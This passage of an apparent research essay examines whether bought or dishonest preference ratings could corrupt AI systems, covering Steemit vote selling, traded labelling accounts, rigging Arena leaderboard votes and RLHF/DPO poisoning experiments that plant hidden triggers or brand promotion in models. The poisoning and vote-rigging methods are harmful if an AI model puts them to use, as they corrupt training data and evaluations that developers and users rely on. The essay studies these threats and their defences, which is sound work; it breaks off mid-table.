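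Other sellers adapted. Smartsteem, a vote-selling service, promised in *The Future* (2019) not to sell downvotes and planned to pay stake lenders 110% of what it earned by selling their votes, up from 100%. For the time being, it meant to cover the extra 10% from its profits on selling other users' votes. In *Manual Curation & Changes to Bid-Bot*, Smartsteem announced that it would offer vote buyers a fixed return instead of having them bid, and that it would start choosing some posts by hand.

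None of this shows which change reduced vote selling. The split, the curve, the free downvotes and the smaller pool all took effect on the same day, along with a shorter penalty period for early votes. Users were also campaigning against vote selling under the slogan "#newsteem", which might have changed behaviour without any new rules. According to one commenter on trafalgar's post, the price of STEEM had fallen from about $6 at its peak to around $0.30, so vote sellers were already earning much less in dollars. *A Review of Steem Stats* finds that the number of active accounts kept falling at the same steady rate after the hard fork. There was no similar site under the old rules to compare with.

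Before the new rules took effect, *A serious attempt at repairing the STEEM Economic Improvement Proposal* applied the new split and several versions of the curve to a few weeks of recent transactions. The only clear change in incentives it found was a lower return on using bid bots. But the calculation assumes that people keep voting as they did before, and it covers only the split and the curve.

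### Downvoting as peer punishment

Sun, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Downvoting in Blockchain-based Online Social Media Platforms*, studied Steemit's downvotes from April 2016 to March 2020. About 83% of downvoters cast no more than ten downvotes in a quarter. Fewer than 4% cast more than 100, and about 14% of these heavy downvoters were suspected bots, compared with 2.6% of all downvoters.

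The paper identified bots by account names made of a word and a number, such as "cheetah01". This rule would wrongly include a person called "maria85" and miss a bot called "buildawhale". The percentages are also shares of accounts, not of votes or stake, so they don't measure how much of the punishment the bots carried out.

About 9% of downvotes were between users who had downvoted each other, which Sun and colleagues take as possible retaliation. Some of these pairs may just have disliked each other's posts. But the count misses anyone who retaliated from a second account or held back from downvoting for fear of revenge. That fear had some basis, since one user who downvoted a low-effort post with $40 of rewards in September 2019 reported getting three downvotes in return.

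The paper found no sign that users were targeting particular topics. This result is the most relevant to purchased influence, since a buyer who wanted to bury a point of view would produce that pattern. But the analysis sorted all the posts into six groups, such as "money" and "content", which are too broad to reveal a campaign against one company or opinion. The study also covers only seven months after the hard fork, and its overall figures combine those months with the years when downvotes were costly.

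Much of the community left Steem in March 2020, during a fight for control that followed the sale of the company behind Steemit. They copied the blockchain and continued on the copy, named Hive. Sun and colleagues describe Hive as having much in common with Steem. A count of purchased votes on Hive, like Li and Palanisamy's for Steemit, could help show whether users kept up the pressure on vote sellers after the first months, but nobody seems to have published one.

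## Reports from the data-labelling industry: traded accounts and fake work

People who trade accounts for AI training work advertise openly on Facebook, as bid bots did on Steemit, but no public ledger records their sales. The evidence comes from reporters who answered the advertisements and from documents leaked from vendors. Researchers have also measured how often online workers use a chatbot to do their tasks.

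### Reporters in the account market

For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, two reporters posed as people offering accounts and as a buyer. They focused on Outlier, a Scale AI platform that adjusts its pay to local wages. An account registered in Spain or Canada earns much more than one in Kenya, so someone in Nairobi can profit by working under a Spaniard's name.

The reporters joined a WhatsApp group of about 1,000 members under the name "Bartolome", using a Spanish phone number. A man with a Kenyan number who called himself Felix offered to open an Outlier account in Bartolome's name. Felix connected through a residential proxy, which made his internet traffic appear to come from a home in Spain. The reporters stopped when Outlier asked for photo ID. Felix said he got ten accounts a day this way, but nobody has checked that figure.

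Bartolome then tried to buy an account. Another member, Rehan, asked $70 for one that supposedly paid $35 an hour. After he was paid, he asked for $30 more for a tool to get past fraud checks, then another $50. The reporters gave up, having paid $100 and received nothing. At least some sellers in this market are therefore swindling people looking for work, so counting advertisements would overstate the number of working accounts.

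In a second experiment, the reporters posed as "Tudor", a Romanian offering 40% of an account's earnings to whoever did the work. Six people from Kenya discussed the offer with them. One, Victor, said that the owner of a Canadian account gave him 50%. Another sent images from an Italian account he had worked on, with dates and project names. A third, Mugo, offered a whole team of workers and complained that Outlier had blocked 40 of his accounts for reasons he didn't understand. AlgorithmWatch doubts Mugo's claim to be a project lead at Outlier's sister company Remotasks, which had already left Kenya. He may have exaggerated the 40 accounts too, though someone asking for work would have little reason to invent blocked accounts.

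Outlier did not directly answer when AlgorithmWatch asked whether it could be certain who was doing the tasks. Its spokesperson said that every contributor must pass identity verification before starting, and that the company monitors behaviour and deactivates suspicious accounts. The identity check would not stop Felix's method, because the documents are genuine and belong to a resident of Spain. The monitoring evidently catches some people, including Mugo, and an Outlier worker in Germany told the reporters that bans had increased.

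The trade extends beyond one WhatsApp group. Business Insider's *AI training is booming* describes at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real and fake accounts. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after Business Insider pointed them out. The leading AI training companies ban account reselling, and internal documents show that Scale AI had struggled for years with fraudulent and duplicate accounts. We can't infer from this what share of ratings comes from traded accounts, since a group can have many offers but very few sales.

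### What a traded account changes

Victor may be as good at mathematics as the Canadian whose account he uses, but the vendor verified the Canadian and doesn't know who Victor is. If a developer wants to know which answers Canadians prefer, Victor's opinion is the wrong data, even if it is sincere. If a project needs a chemist, the degree on file may belong to an account owner who has never seen the questions.

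The vendor also loses its main way of punishing bad work, because a person whose account is closed can rent another. Barring whole countries may even help the people who sell accounts. When Remotasks stopped operating in Kenya in March 2024, workers who had learned the job there lost their legal way of doing it. AlgorithmWatch suggests this is one reason why so many of the workers it met were Kenyan.

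One person who controls many accounts can defeat checks that compare raters more easily on a small project than on a large one. Suppose a vendor assigns three accounts at random to each item, and one manager controls 40 of the project's 1,000 accounts. The manager will hold at least two of the three on about 0.5% of items. On a specialist project with only 100 accounts, the same 40 would hold a majority on about 35% of items. This matters less if a different person works on each account and judges honestly, as members of a team like Mugo's might. But the manager could tell them all which answers to prefer, and their agreement would look independent to the vendor because it came from 40 people in several countries.

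Such a manager would be useful to someone who wanted to buy influence, because the manager already has the accounts and a way of paying the people who use them. Recruiting 40 separate raters would be slow and risky. The images that workers sent to Tudor suggest that some workers would also show a stranger which projects they were on, although a project's codename might not reveal the customer.

The manager would want a good price, because dishonest ratings could get all forty accounts blocked and cut off the income from them. But if Felix is right that he can open ten a day, replacing them would take less than a week, and the risk of a ban would add little to the bribe. No one in AlgorithmWatch's investigation offered to sell ratings or asked to buy them.

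### Spam in Scale AI's work for Google

Other workers cheated by submitting junk. Landymore, in *The AI Company Zuckerberg Just Poured $14 Billion Into*, summarizes internal documents that Inc. magazine obtained about "Bulba Experts", a Scale AI programme for training Google's AI. The programme required experts in various fields, but according to the documents, contributors flooded it with gibberish, false information and GPT-written reasoning between March 2023 and April 2024.

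A former worker who had managed the review of submissions told Inc. that nobody verified the degrees that clients required, and that Scale once "dumped 800 spammers" on the team. Many spammers got paid, and some of those Scale caught came back using a VPN. Another former worker said, "They had no authentication at the beginning" (Inc., quoted in ArnoldIT's *AI Management*, 2025). In memos, Scale called for shutting out contributors from certain countries, including Egypt, Pakistan, Kenya and Venezuela.

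Scale's spokesperson, Joe Osborne, told Inc. that the article was full of inaccuracies and that Scale had safeguards "to detect and remove spam before anything goes to customers". Scale could have paid a spammer and still deleted the work before Google received it, so the payments alone don't prove that the safeguards failed. But the former review manager also said that there weren't enough people to track the spammers down, which is hard to reconcile with Scale's statement. Only a comparison of what contributors submitted with what Google received could show whether the safeguards worked.

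Either way, this was shirking, since the spammers had no apparent interest in what Google's model would say. They were also easier to spot than raters who click on preferences at random, because a reviewer can recognise gibberish in a written answer but can't tell from a click whether the rater read anything.

### Raters who ask a chatbot

Vendors now fire people for using AI to do their work. For *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, Cox (2026) spoke to three contractors on OpenAI projects, some of which have more than 10,000 workers. Two of the three said people had lost their jobs for using AI, and one contractor admitted using it and shared what appeared to be a termination letter. Mercor, which two of Cox's sources had worked for, said its contracts strictly prohibit the practice and it immediately removes anyone it catches.

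On Google's project, Scale had advised supervisors to use an AI detector called ZeroGPT. The instructions Cox obtained forbid reviewers to use AI detectors because the tools are unreliable. Reviewers must instead judge the overall pattern, looking for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and very fast work. They must not tell the worker what made them suspicious. Of these signs, only speed would expose a worker who asked a chatbot which answer was better and then clicked on that answer.

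No study seems to have measured how often workers in paid AI training use chatbots to produce their answers, but there is good evidence from Prolific, a site where researchers recruit paid participants. In *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026) examined the chat histories and Prolific records of 408 weekly ChatGPT users who agreed to share them. They looked for chats that took place during a study and supplied some of the answers. About 68% of the workers had used ChatGPT this way at least once, but only 1% of their 712,930 submissions were affected, and 21 workers accounted for 64% of those. The share of submissions affected did not detectably rise between December 2022 and February 2026.

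About half of those submissions involved choices, ratings or other fixed-format answers, which Prolific's AI detector does not screen. Researchers approved payment for 99.6% of the assisted work, including all 60 submissions that had a payment decision and whose chats showed that the study had banned AI.

The figure for AI training could be higher than 1%. Sehgal and colleagues saw only ChatGPT histories, and three quarters of the workers also used other AI services. They also found more AI assistance on longer and better-paid tasks, and expert rating work is often long and well paid. The figure could also be lower, because they studied only regular ChatGPT users, which probably raised the estimate, and because some vendors track workers' screens, which may deter AI use.

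Other recent estimates are much higher, largely because they measure something else. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, ran a survey about drones in July and August 2025 and checked the written answers for signs of AI use, such as pasted text. They suspected it in under 10% of participants on Prolific and over 80% on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. Each version of the survey had only about 50 participants, and Xu and Malkin could not confirm their suspicions. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) reports that 45% of participants in one Prolific study copied or pasted text. That is an upper limit on AI use, since people also copy and paste for other reasons.

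The oldest estimates come from summarizing text, a task that suits chatbots especially well. Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West (*Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, 2023) asked Mechanical Turk workers to summarize scientific abstracts and estimated that 33% to 46% used AI. In a follow-up on Prolific, Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (*Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work*, 2023) estimated that about a third did. Asking workers directly not to use AI, and showing them the abstract as an image so they couldn't copy the text, cut the estimated rate from 28% to 16%.

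Software can now complete a whole survey without a person. In *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate*, Rilla, Nussberger and colleagues (2026) tested nine AI agents and found that some could run on a home computer with no usage fees. The agents were far easier to detect from their written answers than from their numerical ratings, so they would be harder to catch in tasks that collect only preference labels. Rilla and colleagues recommend stronger identity and account verification. This would make it harder to create fake participants, but someone who rents a verified account could still let an agent do the work.

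### Many raters, one chatbot

Developers often collect several ratings per item because people tend to make different mistakes. This stops working if the raters all consult the same chatbot. Suppose each question has two possible answers, and people and the chatbot each pick the wrong one 20% of the time.

| Raters per item | Majority wrong if people judge independently | Majority wrong if all copy the chatbot |
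|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 3 | 10.4% | 20% |
| 9 | 2.0% | 20% |

With three raters, two copiers are enough to produce the 20% in the right-hand column, because they always outvote the third. The copiers don't need to know each other or agree on anything, because each has found the same way to save time.

Raters who copy from the same chatbot would also look like better workers. Two independent people who are each right 80% of the time will agree on 68% of two-choice questions, while two copiers would agree on all of them. A vendor that judges raters by their agreement would therefore keep the copiers and might drop the people who were reading the questions. Gold questions would catch only the copiers whose chatbot got those questions wrong.

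Real copying would be less uniform, since workers use different chatbots and word their questions differently, and the same chatbot can answer the same question in different ways. The available evidence also concerns writing, not ratings. In the follow-up study by Veselovsky and colleagues, summaries that a classifier labelled as machine-written scored 45.6% for similarity, against 27.1% for the human ones. For *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026) surveyed 100 researchers who had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four had noticed AI use, and about a third of those named high similarity between workers' answers as one of the signs.

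On matters of taste, raters who copy a chatbot that prefers B have the same effect as raters bribed to report B. If 60% of honest raters prefer A and 1% of all raters copy the chatbot, the rate Sehgal and colleagues found, A's share would fall only to 59.4%. At the rate Xu and Malkin suspected on Mechanical Turk, it would fall to about 12%, if people were as willing to use AI for ratings as for writing. A model trained on those ratings would mostly learn the chatbot's tastes.

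### Has anyone paid raters to favour an answer?

None of these investigations and studies describes an outsider paying raters to favour an answer, a brand or a viewpoint. The closest case is a contractor for various AI companies who told Cox that they felt guilty about the job and sometimes deliberately chose the worst output to sabotage the training. This was not ordinary shirking, but it was not purchased influence either, since Cox mentions no outside payer.

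The contractor doubted that it made much difference, and the arithmetic supports this. Suppose honest raters would split 60 to 40 in favour of answer A over answer B. If 10% of raters instead choose whichever answer they like less, the split becomes 58 to 42. If a buyer gets that 10% to vote for B, it becomes 54 to 46. Saboteurs acting alone have less effect because they disagree about which answer is worse, so their votes partly cancel out.

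Someone may have paid raters in this way undetected, since both sides of a bribe have reason to keep quiet. The industry's secrecy also keeps workers from speaking out. One told AFP that an employer had failed to pay her about $900, but a non-disclosure agreement prevented her from naming the company. Long supply chains make it even harder to see what is going on. Tech Policy Press' *How AI's Labor Supply Chains Fail Workers* cites a count of almost 500 companies in AI data collection and labelling, with five large technology firms together using at least 30 intermediaries.

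The lack of a known case of bribery is more reassuring if a bribe would be likely to come out. If someone initially saw a 20% chance that bribery had happened, the lack of a known case should lower their estimate to about 18% if the public had a 10% chance of hearing about it, and to about 2% if that chance were 90%. These numbers are illustrative, but the first case seems closer to the truth for a small scheme. Account sellers are easy to find because they have to advertise, and Cox heard about the sabotage because a worker chose to talk.

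A large scheme would be harder to hide. Some workers speak to reporters despite their contracts, and a buyer who approached hundreds of workers would probably reach one who would talk. But a buyer who dealt only with the manager of 40 accounts would need to trust only that manager, who could tell the workers which answers to prefer without explaining why.

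## Public votes on chatbots: rigging experiments and platforms that pay voters

Researchers can test how hard it would be to rig public votes on chatbots, but they can't easily test whether a vendor's raters would take a bribe. The best-known ranking of AI models depends on public votes, and its operators have released more than a million of them.

Arena is a chatbot ranking that began at UC Berkeley in 2023 as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. A visitor types any prompt, reads answers from two anonymous models picked at random and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. Arena ranks the models by fitting a Bradley-Terry model to the results of these "battles". The same formula links preference labels to reward scores, but Arena uses it to give each AI model a single score, whereas a reward model scores each answer. Arena invites users in its *FAQ* to vote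 as often as they like.

### Who would want to rig it

A high rank brings a developer publicity and customers. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, wrote that people were judging billions of dollars of investment by these scores. Arena, which sells detailed evaluations to AI labs, raised $200 million in October 2026 at a valuation of $3.1 billion, according to IT之家's *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026).

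Gamblers also have a reason to rig the votes. On 31 December 2026 two prediction markets, Kalshi and Polymarket, will settle bets on the best AI model using Arena's text ranking, according to the betting guide DeFi Rate. One such contract in 2025 drew 531 traders and $447,000 in trading, according to Struct, a site that tracks these markets. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have rigged Arena's votes and made thousands of dollars by betting on the result. Arena replied that its defences would stop such an attack, but did not show that they had stopped this one. Even if the claim is true, the user cast the votes rather than buying them.

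### Recognising a model and voting for it

An attacker who wants to promote one model must first recognise its replies, since the site hides the names. Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that a simple program could do this with more than 95% accuracy because models differ in their wording. Recognition is easier because attackers on Arena write their own prompts and can choose ones that models answer very differently.

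Huang and colleagues then simulated the attack offline, using about 1.7 million real votes. Their attacker voted for the target model whenever it seemed to appear and abstained otherwise.

| Move | Votes cast | Battles entered |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

They tried eight one-place moves, up or down, among the top five models. Six took fewer than 1,000 votes, and the hardest, pushing the third-placed model down to fourth, took 3,125. Low-ranked models were usually easier to move because they started with fewer votes.

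The attacker had to enter so many battles because the target rarely came up. This makes the attack easier to notice, since few honest users would enter 45,000 battles and vote in only 696 of them.

### Why votes on other models count

Chatbot Arena had more than 190 models at the time, so any one of them appeared in only about 1% of battles. Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, avoided this problem by rigging votes in every battle. Votes in battles without the target model can also change its rank, because each model's Bradley-Terry score depends on the others'.

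Suppose models A and B have never been compared directly, but each has been compared with model C in 1,000 battles. A won 600 of its battles and B won 650, so A's score is 0.41 above C's and B's is 0.62 above. Someone then adds 100 false votes for C over B. B has now won 650 of 1,100 battles, so its score is only 0.37 above C's, and A ranks above B although no new votes involved A.

In simulations on about 1.7 million past votes, Min and colleagues found that a few hundred rigged votes could improve a model's rank. That figure counts every battle the attacker entered, whereas an attack that waits for the target model to appear needs about 10,000 battles or more, by the same count, to gain one place.

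Larger gains took many more votes. With 20,000 rigged votes and full knowledge of which models were answering, the attacker raised a model by about ten places on average, compared with four for an attacker who rigged only the target's battles. The method still raised the target by five or six places when the target never appeared. But the six target models started at around 92nd place on average, so these results don't show that a developer could take first place this way.

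In a more realistic test, the attacker had to guess which models were answering and didn't know how the site chose the pairs. The test used only 25 models and about 23,000 past votes. The two versions of the attack gained about five and three places on average.

In *Leaderboard Hacking*, Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues (2026) tested attacks on about 100,000 Arena votes covering 55 models. Raising a model two or three places took false votes equal to less than 2% of the total. The number needed grew roughly in proportion to the size of the dataset, so the same rise might take up to 100,000 false votes on Arena's main text ranking, which has more than 5 million votes. Smaller rankings, such as those for coding and search, would take far fewer.

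The researchers also moved models up the rankings without any false votes. In one method, they asked only the kinds of question that the target model is unusually good at, then voted honestly. In another, they entered extra copies of a model that loses to the target but does better against the target's rivals. Each method raised some models by up to 15 places. Combining the two raised one model by 45 places, though only nine of the 55 models rose by more than ten.

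### Defences and how well they worked

Huang and colleagues estimated that their attack would cost about $440 if the platform had no defences, nearly all of it for building the program that recognises the target model. Requiring logins or limiting each account's activity forces an attacker to buy more accounts. Ignoring repeated prompts would force the attacker to prepare new ones, at about $2.20 each. At that price, the 45,000 battles needed to lift the second-placed model to first would cost about $99,000.

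That cost would put off most gamblers, but a company with a model to sell could afford it. The company might not have to pay, because it could use its own records to recognise its model's replies.

Another defence is to look for users whose votes don't resemble other people's. In Huang and colleagues' tests, this caught attackers who voted at random when the target model was absent, but missed those who followed the public ranking in those battles. A site could try to catch the second group by publishing a slightly wrong ranking and watching for users who follow it, but this would also mislead honest readers.

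Min and colleagues tried similar checks:

- Suspending users who kept submitting the same non-committal response removed about 80% of the gain from the simplest attack. Attackers can evade this by varying their responses.
- The check for unusual voting also caught one version of the every-battle attack. When the attacker voted normally about 20% of the time, detection accuracy fell to 20%, while the gain in rank shrank by less than 15%.
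- Discarding votes against a model that past scores gave more than a 70% chance of winning cut the gain from about ten places to six or seven.

The last defence also throws away honest votes for underdogs, and in paid feedback it would remove sincere minority opinions.

Checks on votes don't help against someone who votes honestly on a skewed set of prompts. Fleisig and colleagues suggest grouping similar prompts and giving each group equal weight. They also tested a scoring rule that gives less weight to wins by weak models, as a defense against extra copies of models. The rule reduced the largest gain from 15 places to eight, but the average gain rose from 2.74 places to 2.81.

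Buying votes from real people would get past most of these defences. Huang and colleagues concede that stopping a well-funded attacker is almost impossible, because such an attacker could hire many people to vote and avoid detection. None of the three papers simulates this or discusses what the hired voters would charge.

Arena told Huang and colleagues in early 2025 that it knew of no real attempts to manipulate its ranking. It already had bot detection, rate limits and checks for malicious users, and was adding logins and reCAPTCHA. It is hard to tell how well its defences work now. Its April 2026 policy, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, covers how models join the ranking and how the site picks pairs, but not fraudulent votes. Arena's *Product Changelog* has no entry on vote security from May to October 2026. Arena may still run the checks without mentioning them, since describing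 them in public would help attackers.

### Yupp, which paid its voters

Arena's voters are volunteers, but a rival called Yupp rewarded people for comparing answers. Some rewards came in stablecoins, tokens meant to hold a steady value. Bankless' *Yupp* describes the platform's $33 million in early funding, led by the crypto arm of the investment firm a16z, and its plan to use a blockchain to make feedback auditable. Yupp sold the preference data to AI labs, so a dishonest rating could have reached a training set quite directly.

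Paying anyone who signs up gives people a reason to open several accounts and click without reading. There seems to be no published count of how often this happened on Yupp.

Yupp shut down on 15 April 2026. TechCrunch's *Yupp.ai shuts down after raising $33M from a16z crypto's Chris Dixon* (2026) had reported the closure at the end of March. The site had 1.3 million users, according to Failory's *When judging AI became a job*. In remarks reported by YesPress, the founder, Pankaj Gupta, said it closed because AI labs now wanted data from experts and systems that carry out tasks, which made ratings of chatbots "increasingly less critical".

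### Bittensor, which pays for agreement

Bittensor is a blockchain network that pays "miners" to run AI models and "validators" to score their work. It has many separate markets, called subnets, each with its own task. According to Lui and Sun's *Bittensor Protocol* (2025), 41% of each subnet's new tokens went to miners, 41% to validators and 18% to the subnet's creator. Bittensor was still active in May 2026, when the system described in *Agentic, Context-Aware Risk Intelligence in the Internet of Value* (2026) ran on its test network for 57 hours.

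As on Steemit, a validator's score counts in proportion to the tokens behind it. The network finds the stake-weighted median score and lowers scores that are too far above it. Suppose three validators with 40%, 35% and 25% of the stake give a miner scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The median is 0.3, so the 0.9 becomes 0.3, and the miner's average falls from 0.41 to 0.26. A validator with a quarter of the stake therefore can't do much to help a miner it favors, but a group with more than half can set the median.

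The network's founders expected some collusion. *BitTensor* (2020) describes "cabals" of participants who falsely rate one another, and says that the network can't distinguish false ratings from honest ones. It proposes paying less to people whom the majority doesn't trust, which protects the network only if the cabal is smaller than the majority.

On many subnets, a few people could form that majority. Lui and Sun, who work for FLock.io, another company in decentralised AI, analysed records of 121,567 wallets on 64 subnets. On more than half of the subnets, fewer than 1% of wallets held most of the stake. This is partly because many wallets belong to miners, who don't score anyone. But even among validators, the top 1% held about two thirds of the stake on the median subnet. The real concentration may be higher, since one person can own several wallets. The analysis doesn't show that anyone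 colluded, and its data stop in February 2025, when Bittensor changed how it values subnets.

Validators also earn more when their scores are close to the consensus, so they have a reason to copy one another. On Bittensor, this shirking is called weight copying. Lui and Sun found a correlation of about 0.5 between validators' pay and their closeness to consensus, and of 0.80 to 0.95 between pay and stake. But a careful judge and a copier would both be close to the consensus, so these correlations can't show how many validators copied. A network could hide scores until the round ends, but validators could still copy the scores from the round before.

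### How paid training data differs

Public votes are easier to rig than paid ratings because anyone can take part and choose the prompts. A vendor is supposed to verify its raters, and it assigns their work, so an attacker can't simply enter 45,000 comparisons and wait for a useful one.

Assigned prompts also make it harder to recognise a model. Fleisig and colleagues identified models from replies to prompts that ordinary Arena users had written, with over 80% precision for models whose weights are public but only about 40% to 50% for the others. Huang and colleagues reached 95% with prompts they chose themselves, though the comparison isn't exact because they only had to separate one target from the rest. A paid project that asks raters to write their own prompts would let an attacker choose prompts that make a model easier to recognise.

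But a rater bribed to favour answers that praise a certain company doesn't need to know which model wrote them, so anonymity, Arena's main protection, wouldn't stop this. The buyer would find it harder to see results, though, because there is no public ranking to check.

Public votes can also be used to train a reward model directly. In July 2026 Arena launched AutoEval, which ranks new models before enough people have voted on them. Arena trains a reward model on millions of its users' votes and then uses the model's scores in place of new votes. If enough false votes had favoured one developer's models, the reward model might learn to give that developer's style higher scores, even in models nobody has voted on yet. Arena reports that AutoEval's rankings have a correlation of more than 0.98 with its human rankings, but the correlation could also be high if false votes had distorted both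 in the same way.

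## Training experiments: how many corrupted labels change a model

Dishonest ratings matter most if they reach a model's training data. Researchers measure the damage they could do by taking a public set of preference labels, altering a known share, training a model on the result and comparing it with a model trained on the original set. Some researchers try to make the model worse in general, some try to change its answers on one subject, and others try to plant a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain word or phrase, called a trigger.

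Planting a trigger required corrupting between 0.5% and 5% of the labels, while making a model generally harmful required corrupting 25% or more. The researchers altered the data themselves instead of paying raters, so the experiments test what purchased ratings could do to a model, not whether anyone could buy them.

### Hidden triggers

*Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) simulated a dishonest rater on a project that teaches a chatbot to refuse harmful requests. Rando and Tramèr used about 42,500 comparisons published by Anthropic. In each, the same person had written the prompt and picked the safer of two answers. In a random share of the comparisons, they added a trigger to the prompt and swapped the labels so that the more harmful answer was marked as the safer one. They then trained reward models and chatbots based on Meta's Llama 2,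 with 7 billion or 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model).

The reward model was easy to corrupt. With no altered labels, the smaller version scored the safer answer higher in 73.3% of test comparisons that contained the trigger. Altering 212 labels, or 0.5% of the total, reduced this to 42.5%. That is below the 50% expected from guessing, so the trigger now made the model favour harmful answers. Accuracy on prompts without the trigger stayed at about 74%, so a developer running ordinary tests would not have noticed the change.

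The chatbot was harder to corrupt. Rando and Tramèr trained it with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method, and the hidden behaviour appeared only after they altered about 5% of the labels. For a single topic, murder, 3% was enough, but the behaviour then spread little to other topics. They suggest that the method tolerates false labels well because honest raters often disagree.

Developers can also skip the reward model and train the chatbot directly on the comparisons. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does this by making the preferred answer more likely relative to the rejected one, while keeping the model close to its starting point. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) notes that DPO and training with a reward model have the same best solution in theory. One may still be more vulnerable to bad data than the other.

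*Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (Pathmanathan, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2024) tested DPO on three models with 7 billion parameters, using the same Anthropic data. The attack also needed 4% to 5% of the items when they were picked at random, but altering the 0.5% likely to have the most influence had a similar effect. GPT-4 rated the harmfulness of Llama 2's answers to prompts with the trigger on a scale from 1 to 5. After five passes through the data, the average was 2.26 with 0.5% of items altered at random, 2.93 with 5% altered at random and 3.42 with 0.5% chosen for their likely influence.

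Choosing those items required a copy of the model already trained on clean data. The best items for Llama 2 were almost entirely different from those for the other two models, so a rater who doesn't know which model they are training would struggle to pick them.

*PoisonBench* (Fu, Sharma and colleagues, 2024) extended these tests to 22 models with up to 32 billion parameters. The researchers altered 3% of an Anthropic dataset so that a trigger would make the model mention Tesla, Starbucks, Trump or immigration. On average, mentions rose by less than one percentage point in the most resistant model and by 82 points in the most vulnerable. Larger models weren't reliably safer. In the Qwen 2.5 family, the rise was 8 points in the smallest model, 78 in the one with 14 billion parameters and 54 in the one with 32 billion.

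In this test, Fu and colleagues rewrote the winning answers to include the name, which a rater who only compares answers can't do. Their second test was closer to a rater's job. They swapped the labels on 5% of another dataset, again with a trigger, so that the answer that was worse on one quality won. In the largest model, attacking helpfulness cut the helpfulness score by 56 points, while attacking honesty cut the honesty score by only 11.

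Fu and colleagues also varied the share of altered data and fitted a formula to the results. For Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters and the name Tesla, it is

ln f = 143.37r − 7.41

where f is the share of answers that mention Tesla and r is the share of altered data. It gives these values:

| Data altered | Answers that mention Tesla |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.06% |
| 1% | 0.25% |
| 3% | 4.5% |
| 5% | 79% |

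Each extra percentage point of bad data multiplies the mentions by about four. In this case, the formula from Fu and colleagues implies that 1% has very little effect and that most of the change comes between 3% and 5%. They nevertheless conclude that even a minimal amount of bad data can change a model substantially.

### Promoting a company or a false claim

Someone who buys ratings to promote a company would probably want the model to mention it in ordinary conversations, without a trigger. In *Best-of-Venom*, Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues (2024) tried to make a model mention six names, including Coca-Cola, Pfizer and Shell, favourably or unfavourably. They added 3,500 comparisons to a set of 349,000 taken from Reddit votes (1%), and 2,000 to a set of about 44,000 from Anthropic (4.6%). The reward model had 3 billion parameters and the language model 11 billion.

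In each of three training rounds, the language model wrote 32 answers per prompt and was trained on the one the reward model ranked highest. In 18 of the 24 cases, the name became more frequent over the rounds and by the end appeared with the intended slant in at least 10% of the top-ranked answers. In ten of the twelve favourable cases, it appeared in at least 95% of them, which any user would notice. The reward models remained about 72% accurate on ordinary comparisons.

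These results probably overstate what bribed raters could do, because Baumgärtner and colleagues also put promotional answers into the examples that the language model learned to imitate before the ratings had any effect. They infer that corrupting the comparisons alone would probably work only if the original model already mentioned the name in more than 5.3% of its answers. Raters can reward only what the model writes, so it would be much easier to promote Coca-Cola than an unknown start-up.

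Two later studies also suggest that comparisons are a weak way to teach a model new content. *PoisonForge* (2026) trained models to imitate example answers. Altering ten examples, 1% of the set, gave an average attack success rate of 38.8% across 12 models. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) altered 10% of the comparisons in DPO training but had only limited success. The models learned the preference in the altered data, but their own answers only partly reflected it.

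*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studies ordinary users, who can write prompts and vote on the answers but can't edit them. The researchers trained Zephyr, a 7-billion-parameter model, using KTO, a method that learns from individual upvotes and downvotes. In a set of 2,000 examples, 10% promoted a false claim about an invented animal. When the model had to choose between this claim and a correct statement, it chose the false claim 65% of the time, up from 5%. In a test with fake financial news, mixing 100 dishonest examples with 10,000 honest ones raised the share of times the model chose the false story from 34% to 73%.

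The effect was much weaker when the model answered in its own words. With up to 5,000 examples, as many as 40% of them dishonest, the model's answers still reflected its earlier training. When Hillel and colleagues made half of 10,000 examples dishonest, the false claim appeared in only 16% of answers. Insecure code was an exception. With 200 dishonest examples out of 2,000, the model wrote the insecure version in 60% of open-ended tasks, perhaps because it was already able to.

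Hillel and colleagues describe the effect under DPO as comparable to the effect under KTO, but their DPO figures are far lower. They report 5% in open-ended answers and 11% in the forced choice, though it isn't clear whether the 11% is a rate or an increase.

### General harm, and how much work each aim would take

Reward models tolerate random errors well. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) describes a reward model based on Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters, whose training data contained a known share of random labels. Its accuracy on a standard benchmark fell from 84.3% to 80.4% when a quarter of the labels were random, and to 75.7% when half were. (Some random labels are right by chance, so the share of wrong ones was lower.)

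Deliberately making a model harmful without a trigger also takes a lot of bad data. Pathmanathan and colleagues had to flip 25% of the labels, chosen for their influence, to match the effect of flipping 50% at random. They call this impractical in a real setting.

A share of a dataset is easier to picture as working time. If a project collects 100,000 labels, 1% is 1,000, or one rater doing 40 a day for 25 days. At the same pace, the altered data in the main experiments would have taken one rater this long:

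| Aim | Experiment | Altered data | Days of work |
|---|---|---|---|
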